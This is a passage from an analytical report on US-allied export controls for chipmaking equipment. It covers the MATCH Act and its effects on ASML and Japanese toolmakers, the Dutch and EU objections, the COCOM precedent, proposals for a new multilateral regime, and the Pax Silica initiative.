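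Servicing restrictions could therefore affect China's chip production sooner than a ban on new sales would. They would apply to the machines that Chinese companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024, which the earlier controls left in place. They would also affect ordinary chips for cars and appliances, because the April bill covers all of SMIC's factories.

### What ASML and its Japanese competitors could lose

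Chinese customers account for about a fifth of ASML's revenue, according to IO+, down from 36 per cent in 2024. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports that the investment research firm Morningstar estimated the bill could threaten €5 billion to €7 billion of the company's sales in China. That would be 15 to 21 per cent of ASML's 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) gives a higher figure of up to $9 billion.

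These are estimates of the sales at risk, and ASML's actual loss could be much smaller. Morningstar thought demand was strong enough for ASML to sell most of the machines elsewhere. ASML could not replace its Chinese service income this way, because the installed machines would stay in China.

The effect on Japanese companies would depend on what they sell. Nikon is the only manufacturer of immersion scanners besides ASML, and the April bill would bar it from selling them to Chinese-owned factories anywhere in China. Canon, which makes less advanced lithography machines, would lose sales to the covered factories, and would lose more if US officials applied the general test to older scanners.

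Tokyo Electron may have more to lose relative to its size than ASML. It relied more heavily on China in 2024, and it has developed cryogenic etching equipment of the kind the April bill names. It also has direct competitors in the United States, so its Chinese customers might be able to buy from them if American and Japanese licensing decisions differed.

The bill requires the United States to apply its countrywide controls to the same equipment made in American factories, so American manufacturers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research could also lose some of their remaining sales in China.

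### The sponsors' case

Baumgartner argues that the act would keep the "world's most advanced microchip manufacturing equipment" out of China. The sponsors mainly argue that US controls have limited value while Chinese factories can buy or maintain similar equipment through allied companies. The rise in ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines to China between 2022 and 2024, especially the NXT:1980i, supports this argument.

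The bill's supporters also argue that the current rules treat American companies unfairly. In its *STATEMENT* endorsing the bill, the Vandenberg Coalition complains that Dutch and Japanese companies can sell and service tools in China while American companies face restrictions. Like the earlier complaints of unequal treatment, this one is more convincing for etching and deposition equipment than for scanners.

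Supporters can also point out that voluntary alignment has been slow and gave Chinese companies time to stockpile machines. A fixed deadline would give allied governments a reason to finish negotiations, but announcing it months in advance would give Chinese buyers another chance to stockpile. The April bill requires officials to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling if they extend the deadline.

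Concern about Nvidia has also helped the MATCH Act's sponsors. The defence bill combines the act with the two AI chip bills that Congress was already considering, and support for all three grew after the revelations about Megaspeed. Combining them could also make the American request easier to defend abroad. According to McGuire, the package would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, so Washington would be restricting one of its own most valuable companies while asking the Netherlands to restrict ASML.

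### The Dutch and European objections

The Dutch government objects above all to another country deciding what Dutch companies may export. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He also warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all.

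That could happen under the broadest reading of the April bill, if officials added dry scanners to the list. Even then, ASML could sell to the exempt foreign-owned factories. McGuire's description of the defence bill refers to "several" advanced tools, which suggests a narrower ban.

Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the act "extremely ill-advised" and said that existing rules and agreements made it unnecessary. The Dutch argument is strong for EUV machines, which the Netherlands has not licensed for export to China since 2019. It is weaker for the NXT:1980i, because that machine can also make advanced chips and ASML kept selling it to China in large numbers after the first controls.

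The government has made its case repeatedly in Washington. By June 2026 Dutch ministers had travelled there twice in a short period to discuss the bill, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). Sjoerdsma returned for further talks on 9 and 10 December, after the MATCH Act had been added to both drafts of the defence bill.

The European Commission shares the Dutch objection to American decisions about European exports. IO+ reports that trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said allies should agree on such restrictions through consultation. The act provides for talks, but if an ally proposes a narrower control that does not have the same practical effect, US officials must reject it and extend American rules to that ally's companies.

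ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Stan. The Nexperia dispute makes retaliation a plausible concern. Beijing has already denounced the three chip measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China might retaliate even if the Netherlands opposed the act to the end and ASML stopped its sales only because of American rules.

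Restrictions could also backfire by encouraging China to replace foreign equipment sooner. Chinese factories already have reasons to buy domestic tools, but a ban on servicing would make foreign machines riskier to buy even where sales remained legal. That could bring China's toolmakers more customers and experience. But lithography scanners are among the hardest machines to replace, and the bill would restrict components that Chinese manufacturers need to build them. Substitution therefore seems a greater risk for etching, cleaning and deposition equipment than for lithography.

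### How the EU could respond

The EU has two laws for responding to foreign economic pressure, but neither would easily protect ASML.

The blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with particular foreign laws. The EU adopted it in response to US sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, and the Commission could try to add the MATCH Act to the list of laws it covers. ASML would then risk European penalties if it followed the American rules and American penalties if it did not. The statute lets companies ask for permission to comply when refusing would seriously damage their interests, and ASML would have a strong case because it depends on American components. The EU also cannot make an American supplier deliver parts for a machine going to China.

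The Anti-Coercion Instrument, Regulation 2023/2675, fits the situation better. It applies when another country uses or threatens trade measures to make the EU or a member state change its policy. The MATCH Act would specify which controls the Netherlands had to adopt and what would happen to its companies if it refused. If the Council found this to be coercion and negotiations failed, the EU could respond with tariffs or with restrictions on services, investment or public contracts.

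The United States could contest that finding. The regulation requires the EU to consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern and has made a serious attempt to settle the matter by agreement. Washington would point to the military uses of advanced chips, which the EU says it also wants to prevent, and to the 150 days of talks. European governments could reply that talks with a predetermined result are not a serious attempt at agreement.

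The timetable is another difficulty. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and the Council then has eight weeks to decide, or ten in exceptional cases. That adds up to about six months, while the MATCH Act gives allies five. The regulation also covers threats, so the EU could begin before the deadline passes, but it would need to do so early. A qualified majority of member states would have to support a dispute with the United States over one company's sales to China.

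The EU could also bring a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States would probably invoke the national security exception, and the WTO's appeal body has been unable to hear cases since 2019. Even a favourable ruling could come too late to help ASML.

Restricting exports of European chipmaking machines to the United States would put more pressure on Washington than any of these steps, because American chip factories can buy EUV scanners only from ASML. But ASML would lose sales to some of its most important customers, and the shortage of scanners would slow chip production in allied countries. These harms would also make the threat hard to believe.

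### Why the Russia exemption is a poor precedent

Under both the MATCH Act and the US rules on Russia, a government that adopts similar controls frees its companies from American licensing. But almost all the governments that BIS exempted in 2022 had agreed to restrict exports to Russia before the US rule took effect, so the exemption mostly rewarded a decision they had already made. The MATCH Act is meant to change the policy of governments that have so far refused to go further.

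The closest precedent is South Korea, which joined the Russia controls to spare its exporters American licensing. But it was reacting to an invasion, and it had far less trade to lose in Russia than it has in China. The potential costs of the MATCH Act are also unusually concentrated. ASML alone could lose several billion dollars a year, roughly what companies across Europe would have lost from the bans that made their governments hesitate in 2022.

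The standard for exemption is stricter too. In 2022 BIS accepted a promise to adopt "substantially similar" controls. Under the MATCH Act, US officials would have to tell Congress that an ally had put its controls into effect and that they had the same practical result as the American ones. The substitute text would also require officials to monitor how the ally handled licence applications, and to reimpose the US rules within 60 days if they found that the ally had materially weakened its controls in practice.

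The Netherlands has responded to a conditional US rule before. In 2024 it took over licensing of the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which let it decide on each sale itself. Dutch officials would again issue the licences under the MATCH Act, but they could keep that role only by refusing most of the sales that Washington wanted to stop.

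## Proposals for a permanent successor to the Russia coalition

The Russia coalition is an ad hoc arrangement with no founding charter. Since 2022 several authors have proposed a permanent body, built on the coalition or on a smaller group of chip-producing states, that could also restrict exports to China. They often compare it with COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted Western exports to the Soviet bloc until 1994. No such body exists as of December 2026. The United States has instead launched Pax Silica, a looser group focused on AI supply chains.

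### How COCOM worked

The United States and its West European allies set up COCOM in 1949. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) links its purpose to NATO's decision not to match the number of Warsaw Pact troops and weapons. The allies relied on better technology instead, so they had a strong reason to keep it from the Warsaw Pact.

COCOM met in Paris and eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It rested on an informal understanding, not a treaty. Members agreed on lists of munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods, then enforced them under their own laws.

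The main difference between CoCom, the Cold War export control body, and today's Wassenaar Arrangement was that CoCom members could veto individual sales. A government that wanted to let a company sell a sensitive listed item to the Soviet bloc had to ask the other members for an exception, and any of them could block it. For less sensitive items, governments could decide alone and notify the rest.

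COCOM was not always strict, despite the veto. In the late 1970s the United States itself was the largest applicant for exceptions. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, it persuaded the other members to stop granting them for the Soviet Union, a policy that lasted until 1989.

Export controls on China caused one of COCOM's most serious splits. During the Korean War, the members adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Britain wanted more trade with China and dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 despite American objections, and most other members followed.

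### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. COCOM's rules prohibited sales of machines this precise, but the companies got permission to export them by describing them as simpler models.

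An employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to COCOM in 1985. Toshiba Machine denied the accusation when Japanese officials asked, and the case became public only in 1987. US officials said the machines had helped a Leningrad shipyard make quieter submarine propellers. How much they helped is disputed, because Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines were in use.

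In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, and barred their parent companies from US government contracts for the same period. Japan and Norway tightened their own laws. The United States was already punishing allied companies directly when it thought their governments had failed to control them.

The case also showed that the veto worked only on sales that governments submitted to COCOM. Officials in Tokyo and Oslo had accepted false paperwork, so the other members never had a chance to object. A new regime would face the same problem with shell companies that order chips for someone else.

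### Why COCOM ended

When the Soviet Union collapsed, COCOM lost its main target. Its members had begun to cooperate with former adversaries and focus more on weapons proliferation, so they could have reformed the organisation. Instead, they dissolved it on 31 March 1994 and negotiated a new group that included Russia, which became the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Revising export control lists* (2018) describes COCOM as a template for later export control regimes, but Wassenaar did not keep COCOM's veto over sales.

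COCOM also had an easier task than a similar body would have today. Marks (2023), in a paper published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, judges COCOM's controls successful but notes that the Soviet and Chinese economies were largely isolated from the West by choice. China has since become part of the world economy. Marks concludes that the United States cannot succeed alone and should lead in creating a new COCOM. The same facts could support the opposite conclusion, since allies with more trade to lose have more reason to stay out.

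### Wolf and Weinstein's proposal

The most detailed proposal based directly on the Russia coalition came less than three months after the invasion. In *COCOM's daughter?* (2022), Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, and Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, called for a new regime of "techno-democracies" alongside the existing ones. The article argued that the allies had shown they could change their laws to control items outside the established lists, and that in a few months they had built contacts and ways of sharing information that would normally take years to develop.

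Wolf and Weinstein feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments wrote it into their laws and institutions. They set out a sequence of steps:

1. The willing allies record in a common document the controls they have already adopted against Russia.
2. They agree on a charter, modelled on the export control working group of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council.
3. They adopt a first joint control, most likely on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes.
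4. They add further items, buyers and uses over time.

The proposed regime would adopt traditional controls that Russia was blocking elsewhere and address newer concerns, such as surveillance technology, the Chinese and Russian militaries' use of civilian technology, and China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies.

That last aim is the most contentious part of the design. Wolf and Weinstein said the regime must not become a tool of protectionism, and admitted that security measures would be difficult to tell from trade measures. They thought a clear mandate could solve this. But a government could sincerely support keeping chips out of missiles and still see a limit on China's commercial chip industry as help for American companies.

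Members would need laws that let them restrict particular countries, buyers and uses. They would also have to spend more on licensing and enforcement and hire technical experts. In return, they would remove many export control barriers between themselves, and most US extraterritorial rules would not apply to exports from their territory.

Wolf took the idea to the Senate in February 2023. *Plurilateral Controls and a New Export Control Regime Are Needed*, an excerpt from his testimony, argued that joint controls would be more effective and less counterproductive. By then the United States had acted alone against China and reached its understanding with Japan and the Netherlands.

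### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Rogowsky, a trade economist, returned to the idea in *Strategic Export Controls and the G7 Coordination Challenge*, completed in November 2025 and published in 2026. He discusses a "Tech Control Alliance", favoured by some experts, that would supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members would keep common lists, update them almost in real time and share data on licences. Rogowsky says it is an open question whether the alliance is feasible, because governments would have to trust one another and give up some sovereignty.

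He also recommends smaller steps that don't require a new organisation. Governments could tell one another when they refuse an export on security grounds, have their technical experts meet more often, and jointly approach transit countries such as Malaysia and the UAE.

| | COCOM | Wolf and Weinstein | Alliance described by Rogowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 states | A core group of technologically advanced democracies in Europe and the Pacific, not named | The G7, with efforts to bring in others |
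| Scope | Lists of goods for communist countries | Goods, buyers and uses, including controls on particular countries | Common lists of emerging technologies |
| Decisions on sales | Any member could block an exception | National licences under harmonised policies | National licences, with shared data |
| Help with losses | No general compensation, though US aid gave members a reason to comply | Easier trade between members and relief from US rules | No mechanism specified |

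If the Netherlands wanted to let ASML sell SMIC an older immersion scanner that all three bodies had listed, the United States could have vetoed the sale under COCOM's rules. Under Wolf and Weinstein's plan, Dutch officials would decide, but they would follow a policy agreed with the other members. In Rogowsky's proposed alliance, they would know whether Japan had refused a similar sale by Nikon, but could still approve ASML's.

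A COCOM-style veto would also bind Washington. If the members had listed advanced AI chips, the United States would have needed Dutch and Japanese consent before it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January 2026. A veto would answer the allies' complaint that Washington exempts its own companies, but an American president is unlikely to accept one.

None of these plans specifies how members would share their losses. COCOM began when Western Europe depended on American aid, and a 1951 US law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Park proposes that the United States offset some of its allies' costs, and Tan proposes joint retaliation, which would spread the cost of Chinese countermeasures. Relief from American licensing does little for a company like ASML, which would be hurt mainly by losing sales.

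Chen and Tozzi (2026) argue in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that the United States must rally its partners to keep China from getting the chipmaking equipment it needs for its military ambitions.

The Trump administration has instead used bilateral trade agreements. According to Rogowsky, the agreements it signed with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025 committed both countries to align with US unilateral export controls and to prevent their companies from replacing restricted American supplies. This is quicker than founding a regime, but the partners get no vote on the controls they promise to follow. The United States can also demand such commitments more easily from countries that need access to the American market than from the Netherlands, which supplies machines American factories cannot buy elsewhere.

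### What Pax Silica says and who belongs to it

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed the declaration at the launch: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). A separate statement on access to AI had 35 signatories.

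The declaration lists no controlled goods and does not mention export controls or China. The version published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs with its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) consists of beliefs and intentions. The signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to AI technology. In the passage closest to export controls, they note the importance of cooperating on enforcement of "our respective policies to protect sensitive technologies", which leaves each government with its own policy.

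A different version circulated at the launch. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* printed a text that mentioned "coercive dependencies" and protecting technology from "countries or entities of concern". The Japanese version and the copy on a Lithuanian government website have "excessive dependencies" instead and omit the second phrase. It is unclear why the texts differ, but countries that trade heavily with China would find the milder wording easier to sign.

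No licensing rule backs the promise of access, either. In March, Carnegie Endowment (2026) contrasted the promise with the AI Diffusion Rule, which had specified who could buy chips and how many. A signatory therefore cannot claim an exemption from American controls. Singapore, for example, signed a second Pax Silica document, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026, and the next day Washington announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore.

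The San Francisco Declaration is closer to the subject of export controls. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the UK. They agreed to protect sensitive technology from illicit transfer and to set up five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The declaration does not itself ban any trade or create treaty-like obligations, so any new restriction would depend on later national decisions.

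Only half of Pax Silica's ten signatories belong to the Russia coalition. Among the others, the UAE has been a transit point for goods going to Russia, and India's sales of listed components to Russia jumped in 2024. The Netherlands, the EU and Taiwan did not sign, although any serious control on chips or chipmaking machines would need them. Pax Silica has a wider reach than the coalition in some regions but lacks its common rules.

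Pax Silica's practical work has mostly concerned investment and industry. It has a $250 million fund for infrastructure and critical minerals, and its projects include a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot for ports and customs in Panama. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found few tangible results so far. Asia Times reports that Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, has called the initiative an industrial policy. That description fits its current work, though its working groups could later prepare joint controls.

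### Why the Netherlands joined

The Netherlands attended the launch in 2025 but did not sign until 23 June 2026. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma said the country had wanted to act with its European partners, and the European Commission signed for the EU the same day. Sjoerdsma had travelled to Washington mainly to argue against the MATCH Act.

The two positions were compatible because the declaration is not binding. The Dutch government could commit to cooperation without giving up any decision about ASML. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, writes that the cabinet hoped to appear a reliable partner and so convince Congress that the existing restrictions were enough.

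ASML had reason to worry about its reputation. Days earlier, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told the company that the US government feared one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied ever shipping one there, and nobody has published evidence that one reached the country.

The government also expected economic benefits. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) says that the equipment maker ASM International and PhotonDelta, an initiative for optical chips, could benefit from closer work with American and Asian partners. Neither is the company most exposed to the MATCH Act. Signing did not change Congress's course, and in December both drafts of the defence bill included the act.

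### Whether the Russia precedent applies to China

Rogowsky reports that participants in G7 discussions have cited the Russia coalition as a model. The argument is that if 39 countries could align their controls on Russia, a similar group might do so for sensitive technology going to China. This argument depends on five conditions that helped in 2022.

#### A shared threat

Wolf and Weinstein argue that Chinese and Russian policies threaten all the leading technological democracies, but they concede that few problems are as clear as "one country's brutal invasion of another". Rogowsky finds larger differences within the G7. He says Japan and the UK are close to the American view of China as a grave security threat, while many continental European governments also see it as a partner and competitor. He cites the political scientist Øystein Tunsjø, who argues that China is more of a risk than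 a threat to the EU, so the EU can keep its options open.

The United States and its allies still have some common ground. At their 2023 summit in Hiroshima, G7 leaders called export controls a "fundamental policy tool", and the EU says it shares the American aim of keeping advanced chips out of China's military. The condition holds reasonably well for that aim, but not for preserving an American lead in commercial technology, where the allies may be competitors of the United States as well as partners.

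#### Small trade losses

This condition is the furthest from being met. The British government estimated the direct cost of its 2022 measures on Russia at £278 million a year for all British business, whereas the MATCH Act could threaten €5 billion or more of ASML's annual sales. Marks's comparison with COCOM supports the same conclusion.

The House Select Committee on the CCP is more optimistic, arguing that chipmakers would build the same factories outside China and buy their machines there. That might protect equipment makers in the long run, but it would do little to replace lost servicing income or help Samsung and SK Hynix's existing plants. Rogowsky adds that the losses would be uneven. Germany sells machine tools to China and France sells aerospace components, while the American economy depends less on exports and can absorb restrictions more easily.

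#### A clear legal basis

In 2022 Wolf and Weinstein wrote that most allies lacked the legal power to impose controls on particular countries or buyers, except under their new Russia measures. Rogowsky also treats the law as a serious obstacle, especially in the EU, where he says the common control list is tied to what members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can agree on.

The legal basis for allied export controls has improved. The Netherlands used national powers in 2023, South Korea changed its law in 2024, and the EU found a way to list items whose listing Russia had blocked. These changes mostly allow governments to control goods rather than particular buyers. An allied government can therefore usually find a legal basis for controlling a particular machine, but it has none for copying all the American rules.

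#### A common list

The Russia coalition was able to start from control lists its members already shared. No such list existed for the newest chip technology in 2022, but American, European, British and Japanese controls now overlap considerably. A shared list for advanced equipment would therefore be easier to agree on now than when Wolf and Weinstein wrote.

Governments find it harder to agree on controls for less advanced chips. Rogowsky points out that they disagree about whether to restrict ordinary chips or only the most advanced, and that they may need classified intelligence to judge what level of performance matters to a military. One example is the dispute over the NXT:1980i, whose export both the Dutch and American governments control.

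#### A low risk of retaliation

Russia retaliated by cutting gas supplies to several EU members in 2022, but it had little leverage over the coalition's chip industry. China supplies materials and components that the industry needs. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in 2023, and its restrictions on Nexperia's chips in 2025 stopped production at some customers within weeks.

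Retaliation can also turn allies into competitors. In May 2023 China barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from the American memory manufacturer Micron. Rogowsky notes that South Korea did not stop Samsung and SK Hynix from filling the gap. A permanent regime would need a rule against filling such gaps, because otherwise one member's companies could profit from retaliation against another's.

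Rogowsky also sees a way that China's restrictions on minerals could make joint controls easier in future. They convinced some governments that depending on China was dangerous, and led them to look for other suppliers. But new mines and processing plants take years to build, and until then each government has to consider whether China will single it out.

Controls on China have one advantage over those on Russia. The Russia coalition had to track cheap components through dozens of countries, but only the Netherlands and Japan make advanced lithography machines. Three to five governments could therefore control the most important equipment without a new COCOM. However, a single refusal could defeat the policy, so each government would have far more bargaining power than most of the 39 members of the Russia coalition had.
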